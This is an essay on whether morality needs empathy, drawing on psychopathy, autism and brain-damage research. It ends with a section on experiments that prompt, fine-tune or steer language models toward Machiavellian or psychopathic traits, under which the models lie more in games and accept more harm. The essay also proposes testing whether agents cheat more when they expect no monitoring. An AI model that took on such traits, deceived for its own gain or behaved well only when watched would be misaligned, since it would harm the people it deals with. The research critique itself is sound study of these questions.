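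Psychopathic people's callousness usually begins in childhood, yet on average their moral reasoning is close to normal. If an early lack of emotion prevented moral learning, they should reason like Anderson's two patients. Their emotional deficit may be milder than the patients', or they may learn the rules in another way. According to the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical*, the typical psychopathic person does not have this kind of brain damage. Anderson's patients also didn't match the stereotype of the cunning psychopath, since their aggression was impulsive and their attempts to hide what they had done were almost childlike.

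The table compares the groups. A question mark means that the evidence is thin, indirect or conflicting.

| Group | Cognitive empathy | Affective empathy or concern | Moral judgement | Moral reasoning | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | slightly weaker | weaker in self-reports; offenders ? | knows common rules; accepts slightly more sacrifices | close to normal ? | more harm to others |
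| Autism | weaker | mostly normal, especially without alexithymia | normal for deliberate harm; harsher on accidents ? | relies more on rules ? | little sign of more crime ? |
| Alexithymia | weaker ? | weaker | accepts more sacrifices ? | ? | ? |
| vmPFC damage in adulthood | ? | weaker | knows common rules; accepts more sacrifices | normal in the laboratory | poor decisions, but seldom criminal |
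| vmPFC damage in early childhood | ? | weaker ? | more self-interested ? | immature ? | lying, theft and aggression ? |

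## Does the evidence show that morality needs empathy?

Philosophers disagree about whether morality depends on feeling or on reason. Sentimentalists think moral judgements rest on emotions, so someone who felt nothing couldn't really judge that cruelty is wrong. Rationalists think moral judgements come from reason, so someone who thought clearly enough could reach that conclusion whatever they felt. Psychopathic people look like a natural test because they have a reputation for thinking clearly and feeling little. If they also lack morality, that seems to favour sentimentalism.

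Applied to affective empathy, the argument goes like this:

1. Psychopathic people lack affective empathy.
2. Their ability to reason is intact.
3. They lack moral competence.
4. Therefore, affective empathy is necessary for moral competence.

The argument that morality needs empathy works by elimination. If someone reasons normally but their morality is impaired, something other than reason must be at fault, and a lack of empathy is the obvious candidate. The philosopher Shaun Nichols argued in 2002 that psychopathy threatens rationalism. He relied on Blair's report that psychopathic patients didn't distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. Because their reasoning seemed normal, he attributed this failure to their emotions.

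Some philosophers still take the premises for granted. Yoon (2024), in *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths*, asks whether the state may use drugs or surgery to make psychopathic people more moral. He assumes that serious emotional problems make them morally incompetent, but describes his typical offender as having average "instrumental rationality", the ability to find effective ways to reach one's goals.

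### Less empathy, or none?

The evidence better supports the view that people with psychopathy have less affective empathy than the view that they have none. Questionnaires show a clear link between psychopathy and lower affective empathy, but most tests of people rated on Hare's checklist have found no significant deficit. Someone can even reach the checklist's threshold of 30 while scoring 0 on the item for callousness and lack of empathy, because the other 19 items are worth up to 38 points.

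Some of the better evidence for a deficit comes from a 1997 study by Blair and colleagues, described in Sackris's *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*. They measured skin conductance in 18 psychopathic men, all detained for murder or manslaughter, and in a comparison group. The psychopathic men responded less to pictures of crying faces, but just as much to a coiled snake, a shark's mouth and an angry face. So they seem to have been specifically insensitive to distress. But skin conductance may not distinguish feeling sorry for someone crying from merely finding the crying unpleasant, so these men may have lacked personal distress rather than affective empathy or concern.

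The claim that morality needs empathy is about people who have none, so it can't easily be tested by studying people who have less than usual. If these people judge moral questions normally, the little empathy they have may be enough. Poor judgment would show at most that more empathy helps.

### Whether psychopathic people reason well

Psychopathic people do about as well as others on intelligence tests, but those tests don't cover practical reason, the ability to work out what to do, including when to give up a goal that requires too much sacrifice. Maibom (2005) argues in *Moral unreason* that psychopathic people's practical reason is impaired, and that rationalists can therefore explain the moral deficits in psychopathy as well as sentimentalists can.

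Robert Hare describes a man who had forgotten his wallet and beat a shopkeeper to get beer for a party. The man risked years in prison for a few drinks, which was unwise even if he cared only about himself. In experiments, psychopathic people who are pursuing a goal tend to miss information outside their focus and to respond less to punishment. A narrow focus on getting beer might therefore lead a man to overlook both the shopkeeper's injuries and his own risk of prison.

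Hare's checklist also gives points for poor planning, so people who reason badly about what to do are more likely to count as psychopathic.

*On Rational Amoralists* objects that calling amoral people irrational is either empirically false or conceptually problematic. Many selfish people choose effective means to their ends. In the prisoner's dilemma study by Mokros and colleagues, for example, psychopathic offenders earned more than other men by exploiting a forgiving opponent. A rationalist could answer that ignoring other people's interests is irrational even when it is profitable. But that makes amoral people irrational by definition, so their irrationality can't explain why they are amoral.

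Poor planning is also associated mainly with Factor 2 (impulsive and antisocial lifestyle). Burghart, Schmidt and Mier note in *Executive functions in psychopathy* that it has been unclear how far problems with planning, self-restraint and similar abilities extend across the different parts of psychopathy. Sentimentalists would therefore do better to base their argument on people who are cold but plan well, but the existing evidence doesn't show that coldness alone makes people morally incompetent. Among the students Marshall and colleagues studied, coldheartedness was not significantly linked to moral reasoning, and among offenders, Factor 1 (interpersonal and emotional traits) adds little to the prediction of reoffending.

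Coates (2017), in *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, prefers to defend rationalism by arguing that emotions are involved in responding to reasons. He draws on work by the neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues. In a gambling game, for example, someone may feel uneasy as she reaches for a losing deck before she can say what is wrong with it. If her unease is part of how she responds to a reason, then a person who lacks such feelings can't have fully intact reason. The argument from psychopathy would then fail, because it assumes that feeling can be impaired while reason, as a separate faculty, stays intact.

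Rationalists can give emotion this role and still claim that moral rules are rules of reason, and so apply to people whatever they feel. The philosopher Chris Zarpentine divides this into a conceptual claim, that moral requirements would have to be requirements of reason, and a substantive claim, that reason really does require people to be moral. Someone who reasoned perfectly but was unmoved by morality would count against the substantive claim. Anyone who gave up that claim but kept the conceptual one would have to conclude that nobody is really required to be moral. Zarpentine suggests that we may have to give up rationalism to avoid that conclusion.

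### Four things empathy might be needed for

Moral competence covers several abilities, so the argument has several possible conclusions. The table gives the main evidence for and against each.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| People need empathy to judge right and wrong | Psychopathic people accept slightly more sacrifices and may be more lenient about accidents | Most of their moral judgements are close to normal |
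| People need it to be motivated by their judgements | People with callous traits expect to feel less guilt | Guilt, pride or respect for a rule could also motivate people |
| People need it to act well | Psychopathic people do more harm | Impulsive and antisocial traits predict reoffending better than cold ones, and some callous people behave acceptably |
| People need it to develop morally | Two patients with frontal damage from early childhood lacked empathy and reasoned immaturely | Those patients may have lacked fear of punishment, and callous teenagers know most ordinary rules |

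One of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, a child might need empathy to learn why hitting is wrong, but no longer need it as an adult to remember the reason. An adult might judge well without empathy but need it to resist temptation.

Psychopathic people's criminal records show that they often act badly, but this doesn't mean that they can't tell right from wrong. Marshall and colleagues found "at best modest support" for the idea that psychopathic people fail to understand moral principles. If the third premise means that they can't make moral judgments, it is probably false. If it means that they act worse than others on average, it is true, but then the conclusion can only be about conduct.

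Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, makes a similar criticism of the philosopher David Shoemaker, who argues that psychopathic people are not criminally responsible because their emotional deficit makes them insensitive to moral reasons. Finlay finds ambiguities in what Shoemaker means by the deficit, the insensitivity and moral judgement. For instance, "insensitive to moral reasons" could mean unable to recognise them or unmoved by them. Finlay concludes that Shoemaker's argument either changes the meaning of its terms partway through or conflicts with the evidence.

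### Knowing that something is wrong and not caring

Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopathic people know right from wrong but don't care. Philosophers disagree about whether this is possible. Internalists think that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must have some motivation not to do it, though some say this holds only for people who are thinking rationally. Externalists think that judgement and motivation are separate, so someone could sincerely judge that theft is wrong and have no inclination to avoid it.

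An internalist can reply to Cima and colleagues that psychopathic people don't really make moral judgements. On this view, when a psychopathic man says that theft is wrong, he may mean only that other people call it wrong. Sackris lists several philosophers with similar views, including Michael Smith, who denies that psychopathic people make moral judgements in the way others do, and Victor Kumar, who grants them only "proto moral judgments".

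Internalism holds that anyone who makes a genuine moral judgement has at least some motivation to act on it, so bad behaviour alone doesn't refute it. A man who hesitates briefly before stealing his mother's savings may have had a moral motive that was weaker than his greed. A counterexample would be someone who makes a genuine moral judgement but has no moral motivation at all, and the usual tests don't measure either the judgement or the motivation well. But if internalists treat a lack of motivation as proof that a judgement isn't genuine, their view can't be tested.

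A better approach is to look for signs of genuine judgement that don't depend on motivation. Someone who only reports other people's opinions should change his answer as soon as he learns that most people have changed theirs. Someone with opinions of his own might defend an unpopular one, or criticise a law that nearly everyone accepts. Researchers could ask psychopathic people whether eating meat is wrong and, separately, whether most people think it is. If Levy is right that Aharoni and colleagues asked prisoners to predict other people's views, their test can't show whether the prisoners had moral views of their own.

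Even if psychopathic people make genuine moral judgements but don't care about them, a lack of empathy may not be the reason they don't care. A cashier may return a lost purse because she would be ashamed to keep it, without thinking about how its owner feels. Psychopathic people might not care because they lack that sense of shame.

Whether psychopathic people deserve blame is a separate question. Levy explains that philosophers have given reasons to blame them even if they lack some moral concepts: they understand that the law forbids certain acts, and their acts express a lack of moral concern. But Levy thinks we should excuse at least some of them.

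### Two deficits with one cause

Even if psychopathic people lacked both affective empathy and moral competence while their reason was intact, that wouldn't show that moral competence requires empathy, because a common cause could explain both deficits.

A boy born with unusually weak fear might not be alarmed by another child's frightened face or by a scolding, and so might grow up with little empathy and little respect for moral rules. He would have failed to learn the rules because scolding didn't bother him, so more empathy alone wouldn't have helped him learn them.

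A shared cause such as weak fear can produce a misleading correlation. If weak fear correlated at .5 with both low empathy and poor moral competence, and nothing else connected low empathy with poor moral competence, those two would correlate at .5 × .5 = .25. A researcher who hadn't measured fear might conclude that low empathy causes moral incompetence. To check, researchers could follow children who are equally fearful but differ in empathy, and see whether the less empathic ones learn moral rules more slowly.

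Even if a lack of empathy causes psychopathic people's moral problems, other people might be able to be moral without empathy. Someone who goes blind can no longer read print, but many blind people read Braille, so sight isn't necessary for reading. Psychopathic people might fail to find another way to be moral because they are also impulsive or have no interest in finding one.

One morally competent person with no affective empathy would refute the claim that everyone needs it for moral competence. Such a person would be hard to find, though, because a researcher would have to rule out even weak or occasional empathy.

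### Kennett's argument from autism

Jeanette Kennett argued in 2002 that autistic people have found a route to morality that doesn't depend on empathy. Many of them struggle to understand other people but try hard to do the right thing, often by working out explicit rules. Psychopathic people seem to understand others better than autistic people do, yet treat them worse. Kennett concluded that what psychopathic people lack is a concern to act for good reasons, not empathy. This resembles the view of the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant, who thought that moral action comes from respect for principles that reason supports and doesn't require sympathy.

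The main problem with this argument is that it uses "empathy" in two senses. Autistic people mostly have trouble with cognitive empathy, not affective empathy. Kennett's comparison may therefore show only that someone can be moral without being good at reading people, which a sentimentalist can accept. An autistic person's conscience might come from feeling bad after learning that they have hurt someone.

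Kennett could best respond by pointing to autistic people who also have severe alexithymia, since they seem to share others' feelings less. If they were as conscientious as other autistic people, affective empathy would look less important. Patil and colleagues' small study tested such people only on moral dilemmas, so it can't show whether they were conscientious.

Kennett also argues, in *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?* (2006), that rationalist accounts of moral judgement and reasoning are compatible with the evidence from psychopathy. This claim is more modest than the one about autism and easier to defend, because evidence can be compatible with rationalism without supporting it.

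### Emotions other than empathy

Sentimentalists don't have to claim that morality depends on empathy. In *Norms with feeling*, Nichols (2002) argues that telling moral rules from conventional ones requires both knowledge of which acts are forbidden and an emotional mechanism that makes some of those acts seem especially bad. He therefore predicted that people would treat other emotionally charged rules like moral ones. In an experiment, people distinguished disgusting violations, such as spitting at the table, from ordinary breaches of convention in the same ways that they distinguish moral violations.

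Spitting at the table doesn't make anyone cry, so disgust can apparently produce some of the effects Blair attributed to the victim's distress. If Nichols is right, a person with little empathy could still feel that some acts are wrong whatever the authorities say. But the result raises a doubt about the test, because many people would call spitting at the table revolting rather than immoral.

Jesse Prinz, another philosopher, goes further. In *Is morality innate*, Prinz (2007) takes the sentimentalist view that moral norms are grounded in moral emotions, but he has argued elsewhere that morality doesn't require empathy. Anger, guilt, shame and disgust can ground moral norms without it. Someone can be furious about a rigged election, or ashamed of cheating on her taxes, without sharing the feelings of any victim.

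Defenders of empathy can reply that empathy matters most when an act has a victim. Psychopathic people seem to care especially little about harm, which would make sense if weak empathy mainly reduced concern for victims. Defenders can also argue that children need empathy to learn which acts should make them angry or guilty. Prinz could answer that a parent's disapproval can teach this too.

Psychopathy creates a different problem for Prinz. If moral judgements need emotions, people with shallow emotions should have trouble making them, yet psychopathic people mostly give normal answers to moral questions. According to Sackris, Prinz thinks psychopathic people only seem to understand morality and don't have real moral concepts. He may be right, but he needs a way to tell real moral concepts from apparent ones without assuming his theory. It also isn't clear that psychopathic people lack all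 the emotions he has in mind. The low-anxiety prisoners who rejected unfair offers probably felt some anger.

### Whether empathy is a good guide

In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom asks instead whether sharing other people's feelings makes us treat people better. He thinks it often makes us worse at deciding whom to help. We feel more for people who resemble us than for strangers abroad, and more for one sick child whose photograph we have seen than for a thousand children we know only from statistics. Bloom recommends "rational compassion", which means caring about people's welfare and using reason to decide how to improve it.

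People also tend not to feel empathy when it would be inconvenient. Many people who love their dogs eat meat from factory farms and feel very little for the pigs raised there.

Bloom could be right about this even if empathy were necessary for morality. A child might need empathy to discover that other people matter, and later need reason to correct the favouritism that empathy causes.

Less empathy doesn't seem to make psychopathic people more impartial, since they tend to favour themselves rather than distant strangers. A defender of empathy might cite this as evidence. But psychopathic people also report less concern for others, so they aren't a good test of compassion without affective empathy. A better test would be people like the doctor who cares steadily about her patients without sharing their pain. Researchers could compare how such people and more empathic people divide money between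 one identified child and many anonymous children.

### How philosophers chose their evidence

*Philosophers On Psychopaths* (Jalava and Griffiths, 2017) examines the studies and concludes that philosophers have often got the facts wrong. It rejects the common argument that psychopathic people have serious impairments in the abilities behind moral reasoning and behaviour, and so are not morally responsible. Sackris notes that philosophers have often cited Blair's 1995 study, in which only six of the ten psychopathic patients failed to draw the distinction between moral and conventional rules that the comparison group drew.

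Philosophers may have picked up part of this mistake from scientific reviews. Jalava, Griffiths and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?*, describe "coding bias", the tendency of reviews to cite positive findings more often than null ones. Suppose 15 of every 100 tests find a difference, roughly the proportion in Deming and colleagues' count of frontal brain results. A review that cited every positive result but only one in five of the 85 null ones would list 15 positive and 17 null results. Its readers would think that nearly half the tests had found a difference.

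According to University of Toronto Mississauga's *Revisiting ‘The Psychopath Test’*, Hare linked psychopathy to an inability to understand basic moral norms. To try to avoid selective citation, Larsen, Jalava and Griffiths (2020) searched for all the relevant studies in a systematic review, *Are Psychopathy Checklist (PCL) Psychopaths Dangerous, Untreatable, and Without Conscience?* They found that scores on Hare's checklist predict crime, with important limitations, but found no evidence that they predict a lack of conscience.

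Larsen, Jalava and Griffiths say their findings "disprove" widespread beliefs about psychopathy. This is too strong, because many studies in the field are too small to detect a weak link between psychopathy and moral judgement. Sackris reports that their review found psychopathic people as capable as others of making moral judgements, which is evidence against the belief that they can't tell right from wrong. But when people say someone has no conscience, they mean that he doesn't mind doing wrong, and such a person could still pass a test of moral judgement.

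There is also some evidence of a real difference in judgement. Luke, Neumann and Gawronski found that people with more psychopathic traits were less sensitive to moral norms. Participants rated their own traits, so this result doesn't directly contradict a review of people rated on Hare's checklist. But Sackris describes a study by Fede and colleagues that did use the checklist and found that psychopathic prisoners were more likely than others to rate wrong acts as "not wrong". He also claims that attempts to replicate Blair's 1995 study have failed "without exception". Although he criticises selective citation, he overlooks a study of teenagers by Dolan and Fullam, who called their results a partial replication.

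Sackris suggests that researchers haven't found a serious moral deficit because there is no separate moral faculty to damage. Moral judgements seem to use the same brain processes as other judgements. If so, he argues, nobody could lose the ability to make moral judgements while the rest of their reasoning stayed intact. He also argues that weak emotions wouldn't impair moral judgement alone, because people need emotions for nearly every decision. He cites a patient of Damasio's who, after a severe brain injury, stopped speaking because nothing mattered to her.

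But a general ability can matter much more for some tasks than for others. Hearing loss affects a violinist's playing more than her cooking, even though hearing isn't specific to music. Weak empathy could likewise affect how someone treats a victim without affecting what he chooses to eat. Someone's emotions can also be weak in some respects but not others. The men in Blair's 1997 study responded less to crying faces but normally to snakes and sharks.

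These disputes can affect how courts treat offenders. In 2009, the neuroscientist Kent Kiehl testified for the defence in the death penalty case of Brian Dugan, whom clinicians had diagnosed as psychopathic. Kiehl told the jury that emotion probably didn't inform Dugan's choices as it does other people's. Sackris thinks that courts should not reduce a sentence because of a diagnosis of psychopathy while the science is this uncertain, and the small average differences support his caution.

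## Experiments and arguments about artificial agents

A machine without feelings could be a purer case of reasoning without empathy than any psychopathic person. Some philosophers and AI researchers have concluded from the findings on people that a capable agent without feelings would resemble a psychopath, so we should give it empathy or something like it. Others have drawn nearly the opposite lesson, that an agent can learn moral rules and act on them without feeling anything.

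### Two lessons from psychopathy

In *Moral appearances* (2010), the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh starts from the idea that morality depends on emotions. Robots have no feelings, so the most we could do is program them to follow rules. He calls such robots "psychopathic" and thinks they would be dangerous because they would lack full moral agency. As a remedy, he argues that we might build robots that learn to appear to have emotions, and that this is less troubling than it sounds because human morality also relies on appearances.

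This remedy is flawed because Cleckley's patients already appeared to have normal emotions, and this helped them do harm. People will trust a callous agent that seems warm, which makes it more dangerous than one that seems cold. Coeckelbergh's argument may explain why we would come to treat some robots as moral, but it gives little reason to think they would behave well.

Other researchers want machines to have more than the appearance of empathy. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, point out that work on artificial empathy has focused on predicting people's feelings rather than sharing them. They cite *Preventing antisocial robots* (Christov-Moore and colleagues, 2023) for the worry that an agent with only this predictive ability could use it to manipulate people when they are most vulnerable. Schmidtke and Coelho (2022), in *Scales and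 Hedges in a Logic with Analogous Semantics*, likewise claim that conclusions about other people must be based on affective empathy, which they think is impaired in psychopathy but intact in autism. The human evidence is less clear-cut, since tests of psychopathic offenders often find no clear deficit and many autistic people have alexithymia.

The second lesson relies on the finding that psychopathic people know most ordinary moral rules and reason about them almost normally. If they can do this with little empathy, a machine might do it with none. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) defines a value by its function, which is to rank options and guide the choice between them. This definition doesn't require feeling, so a machine could meet it. For example, a trading program could place large orders and then cancel them to mislead other traders about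 demand. If it ranked honest trades above deceptive ones and chose accordingly, it would embody honesty in this sense.

Swoboda and Lauwaert also present evidence from text-based games that agents with an "artificial conscience" or ethical instructions behave more ethically than agents without them. This is evidence that rules can improve conduct, but not that they are enough. An agent may meet a case its rules don't cover, or have a goal that outweighs them.

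Both lessons can be partly right, because empathy might be unnecessary for judging right and wrong but still help motivate good behaviour.

### What psychopathic people have besides low empathy

The comparison with psychopaths assumes that they are dangerous because they lack empathy. But a psychopathic man who robs a shop also wants the money, whereas a program that lacks empathy may have no desires that conflict with other people's interests. A program built to maximise a company's profits, however, has a goal that can have much the same effect as greed, even though the program itself gains nothing.

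Psychopathic people are also often impulsive, and their impulsive and antisocial traits predict reoffending better than their callous traits do. A machine without empathy needn't be impulsive, so it might not cause the kinds of harm that are common in prisoners' records. Planned harm is a better comparison, because callous traits seem to matter more in harm of that kind.

Psychopathic people and language models also learn about morality differently. Psychopathic people grow up with parents and classmates and have bodies that can be hurt. If children need emotional responses to learn why hitting is wrong, a child without those responses may never learn it properly. A language model, which is a program trained on huge amounts of text, learns about hitting from what people have written. It can learn that people condemn hitting without finding a classmate's tears unpleasant, so we can't use a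 theory like Blair's to predict what it will fail to learn.

Finally, it is disputed whether artificial systems have anything like affect. Coeckelbergh assumed in 2010 that robots had none, but admitted that it isn't clear how we could ever find out. Asking them is not much help. *Exploitation Without Deception* (Berg and Lulla, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which features linked to deception and role-play controlled whether language models claimed to have experiences. Features are patterns of activity inside a model that researchers associate with particular topics. A model could also have an internal representation of fear that helps it write about frightened people without being afraid.

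Even if machines feel nothing, psychopathic people would be a poor comparison for them, because psychopathic people seem to have some emotions. The low-anxiety prisoners who rejected unfair offers were probably angry, and Blair's offenders responded normally to pictures of snakes and sharks.

### Telling a model how selfish to be

Researchers can give language models selfish or callous instructions and see what changes, rather than arguing by analogy. Ferraz and colleagues did this with 17 fairly small, openly available models. They gave each model one of five descriptions based on the D factor. The lowest level described someone who puts fairness and cooperation above personal gain, and the highest described someone who ruthlessly pursues their own interests and is willing to harm or manipulate others for gain. The models then played the same imaginary ultimatum game as Hilbig and Thielmann's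 participants, choosing to offer either €20 or €8 out of €40, or deciding whether to accept €8. Including some runs with no description, the experiment produced over 400,000 decisions.

The table compares the models with people, whom Ferraz and colleagues sorted into five levels by their D scores.

| D level | Models offering an equal split | People offering an equal split | Models accepting €8 |
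|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 91% | 90% | 69% |
| Middle | 42% | not stated | 92% |
| Highest | 17% | 34% | 75% |

As proposers, the models resembled people but changed more from the lowest level to the highest. As recipients, they differed from people, whose acceptance rate fell by 76 percentage points between the lowest and highest levels. The models' acceptance rate rose and then fell.

One explanation is that the models followed their descriptions too literally. Someone who is willing to harm others "for personal gain" should accept €8, because they would gain nothing by rejecting it. People with high D scores are often vengeful as well as greedy, but the descriptions that Ferraz and colleagues quote don't mention revenge.

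The models also varied widely, which the averages don't show. Five of the 17 accepted every offer at every level, and one accepted only about 20% overall. Differences between models accounted for 42% of the variance in recipients' decisions, compared with 4% for the description.

Ferraz and colleagues also tested five of the models with prompts that spelled out what each D level meant for the payoffs. With the original prompts, these models accepted less often as the D level rose (a correlation of −.29), as people do. With the new prompts, which presented acceptance as the choice that pays best, they accepted more often as it rose (.46), and all five models' acceptance rates moved further from the human ones.

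The models also had to justify their decisions. The share of justifications that mentioned fairness fell from 89% at the lowest level to 9% at the highest. Recipients' language also changed in this way, although their decisions changed much less. Ferraz and colleagues conclude that the prompts changed what the models wrote without a corresponding change in motivation. But the prompt asked for the decision before the justification, so the justifications may have had no part in producing the decisions. People who decide quickly and then have to explain themselves can also give reasons that had little to do with their choice.

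Ferraz and colleagues also report that the models made equal offers less often than people overall (49% compared with 81%), and suggest that the models are more selfish to begin with. This comparison isn't fair, because the researchers assigned equal numbers of model runs to all five levels, while most of the people must have been at the lower ones.

### Training models on personality questionnaires

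A prompt affects a model only while it is in the model's input. Lulla and colleagues made a more lasting change by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples. They call the resulting models "model organisms" because they want to study bad behaviour in them as biologists study disease in mice.

They first tested 318 people online for comparison with the models. Among the 277 who completed everything, low affective empathy, age and sex predicted about 54% of the variance in psychopathy, and none of the behavioural tasks improved the prediction. The empathy scores came from a questionnaire, so some of this link is again true by definition. People who scored higher on Machiavellianism were more willing to sacrifice someone in moral dilemmas.

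Lulla and colleagues expected affective dissonance, their term for pleasure at other people's suffering, to be the most central link between the dark traits, and they write that their results confirm this. But in the analysis designed to check it, sympathy and compassion came first, psychopathy second and affective dissonance third.

Lulla and colleagues then fine-tuned seven language models on items from questionnaires such as the Mach-IV, paired with the most extreme answers. The Machiavellian version of each model learned from only 36 items. On a different dark triad questionnaire, scored from 1 to 5, the average Machiavellianism score rose from 2.73 to 4.22 after Machiavellian training. Training on the opposite answers lowered dark triad scores, so the rise was not just a side effect of training on questionnaires.

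But the training didn't produce three distinct personalities. Models trained on Machiavellianism ended up with higher psychopathy scores (3.86) than models trained on psychopathy (3.58). For some models, the researchers had to remove 20 of the 64 psychopathy items to comply with OpenAI's rules, which may have weakened the psychopathy training. The overlap between the questionnaires could also explain the result.

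The models also answered the two kinds of dilemma used in process dissociation. In congruent dilemmas the consequences count against the harm, and in incongruent ones they favour it. The last two columns of the table show U (sensitivity to consequences) and D (rejection of harm, not the D factor), calculated from Lulla and colleagues' averages.

| Training | Accepts harm, congruent | Accepts harm, incongruent | U | D |
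|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 50% | .27 | .69 |
| Machiavellian | 54% | 71% | .17 | .35 |
| Psychopathic | 50% | 71% | .20 | .37 |
| Narcissistic | 40% | 68% | .27 | .45 |

The clearest change is that D fell in all three versions, which resembles the most consistent finding in people with psychopathic traits. Lulla and colleagues warn that the fine-tuned models had become worse at following instructions. However, the models accepted about 70% of the sacrifices in incongruent dilemmas, up from about half before training. If they had been answering at random, they would still have accepted about half.

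The fine-tuned models also sent more deceptive messages in an imaginary game in which a lie would earn them more at the other player's expense. The average number of lies, out of three chances, rose from 1.03 to 1.62 after narcissistic training and to 1.53 after psychopathic training. Lulla and colleagues write that the narcissistic result mirrors their human data, where lying predicted narcissism. But their statistical model predicted narcissism in new people slightly worse than guessing the average would have, so the human data showed hardly any pattern for the result to mirror.

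The statistics make the evidence look stronger than it is. The researchers ran each version five times and analysed the runs as separate observations, although they had only seven original models, several of them closely related. All seven are older models, so newer ones might respond differently to the same training.

### Do exploitation and deception come apart?

Berg and Lulla changed a model's internal activity directly, a method called steering. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's activity into tens of thousands of features, and strengthened a few of those features while the model answered questions. To choose the features, they had the model answer 140 questionnaire items as a ruthless character and then as a kind one, and looked for the features that differed most. The top three were labeled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and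 "acting without consequences". For comparison, they also chose three features just by searching the labels for words such as "narcissistic".

The table gives average scores on a dark triad questionnaire and on 12 written scenarios about what to do, both from 1 to 5.

| Condition | Questionnaire | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.56 | 1.38 |
| Features chosen by comparing answers | 3.31 | 2.15 |
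| Features chosen by label | 2.96 | 1.33 |
| Prompt to be Machiavellian, no steering | 4.66 | 4.83 |

The steered model's self-rated callousness rose from 1.77 to 3.73, while its self-rated cognitive empathy fell only from 3.92 to 3.50. Berg and Lulla compare this with people who understand others' emotions without sharing them. But the cognitive empathy score is only a self-rating, and even people's ratings of their own ability to read emotions are a poor guide to their performance.

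The model's answers to the scenarios changed by 0.77 points on a five-point scale. The paper reports this as an effect of more than ten standard deviations. The figure is so large because the standard deviation here measures how much one model's answers varied over five runs, which was hardly at all, rather than how much individuals differ, as it would in a study of people.

They claim that steering increased exploitation but not deception. For example, the steered model was more willing to report a colleague's mistake for its own advantage, but no more willing to conceal a car's defect from a buyer. They suggest that safety training may have protected the model against deception in particular, though they didn't test this.

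Part of the evidence for the claim is uninformative. In a game about sending honest or deceptive messages, the model gave the same answers in every condition, even when the prompt told it to be a manipulative person. It seemed to consistently favor one of the two options. Since even a Machiavellian prompt didn't change its answers, the game is unlikely to show whether steering causes deception.

The two scenarios about deception are better evidence, because answers to them could change. The average of 4.83 under the Machiavellian prompt implies that these two averaged at least 4 out of 5, yet they stayed at 1 under steering. But there are only two of them, and the separation also depends on how Berg and Lulla classified the other scenarios. Letting someone go on believing something false when this is useful counted as exploitation, and taking credit for a team's work counted as grandiosity.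 Steering raised the scores for both, and it also made the model willing to hide a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. A broader definition of deception would have given a different result.

In congruent moral dilemmas, the model accepted 20% of the harms without steering. This rose to 48% when Berg and Lulla strengthened the three features, but also to 40% when they weakened them. If the features simply made the model more or less moral, strengthening and weakening them should have had opposite effects. Some of the increase may come from disturbing the model in either direction.

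Berg and Lulla also tested the three features separately and claim that their combined effect on the scenarios exceeded the sum of the separate effects. But the separate effects they report, 0.19, 0.34 and 0.32, add up to 0.85, which is more than the combined effect of 0.77. The features did affect different scenarios, which is some evidence that the model doesn't have a single mechanism for bad behaviour.

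### Playing a character

None of these experiments shows that a language model has a dark personality. In people, a trait is a lasting tendency that affects what they do in many situations. A short prompt raised the score of Berg and Lulla's model on the dark triad questionnaire from 2.56 to 4.66. If a person's score rose that much in a minute, we would assume he was pretending.

Language models are well placed to do this because they have learned from text by and about people. That text probably includes many of the questionnaires, dilemmas and games used in these studies, and discussions of how selfish people respond to them. Ferraz and colleagues expected some human-like behaviour for this reason, and treat their descriptions as experimental prompts, not as measurements of personality. Like the prisoners in Levy's criticism of the forced-choice test, the models may have been predicting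 other people's answers instead of giving their own.

Questionnaire answers can also fail to predict a model's other choices. When Berg and Lulla steered the features they had chosen by label, the model described itself as darker on the questionnaire but made no worse choices in the scenarios, although it accepted more than twice as many harms in the moral dilemmas. Even in the scenarios and dilemmas, the model only said what it would do.

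Fine-tuning comes closer to creating a trait, because the change remains without an instruction to play a part. To test whether the change is a trait, researchers could give fine-tuned agents long tasks with real opportunities to cheat, and check whether their questionnaire scores predict how often they do. Researchers should also vary whether the agent has reason to expect monitoring, since some people are fair only when others can punish them. An agent that cheated would be dangerous even if its cheating didn't reflect a trait.

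### Building concern into an agent

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, tried to build a form of empathy into simple simulated agents. The design is based on a theory in which agents act to get the outcomes they prefer and to reduce uncertainty. Each agent predicts its partner's next move in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A separate number, λ, sets how much weight the agent gives to the partner's payoff, from 0 (none) to 1 (only the partner's payoff counts). λ represents concern for others, not affective empathy, because nothing in the agent represents sharing a feeling.

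Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. The table shows how many points an agent loses in the current round by cooperating, and how many its partner gains.

| Partner's move | Cost to the agent | Gain to the partner | Agent should cooperate if λ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 2 | 3 | .40 |
| Defects | 1 | 4 | .20 |

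The agent multiplies its own loss by 1 − λ and its partner's gain by λ, then compares the two. If the partner cooperates, the loss is 2 and the gain is 3, so the weighted values are equal when λ = .40 (2 × .60 = 3 × .40).

In the simulations, two agents with λ at .6 both cooperated in 95% of rounds, while two agents with λ at 0 never did, even when they could learn to predict each other. Albarracin and colleagues conclude that predicting a partner doesn't produce cooperation unless the partner's payoff also counts. But the selfish agents considered only the current round, in which defecting always gives a higher payoff, so no prediction could have given them a reason to cooperate. A selfish agent that planned ahead might still cooperate with a partner who would retaliate.

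Planning did increase cooperation in another simulation, where λ was .3 and the partner played tit for tat. Agents that considered one round cooperated 47% of the time, and those that considered two rounds did so 95% of the time. Both had the same concern for the partner, so the extra cooperation came from planning further ahead.

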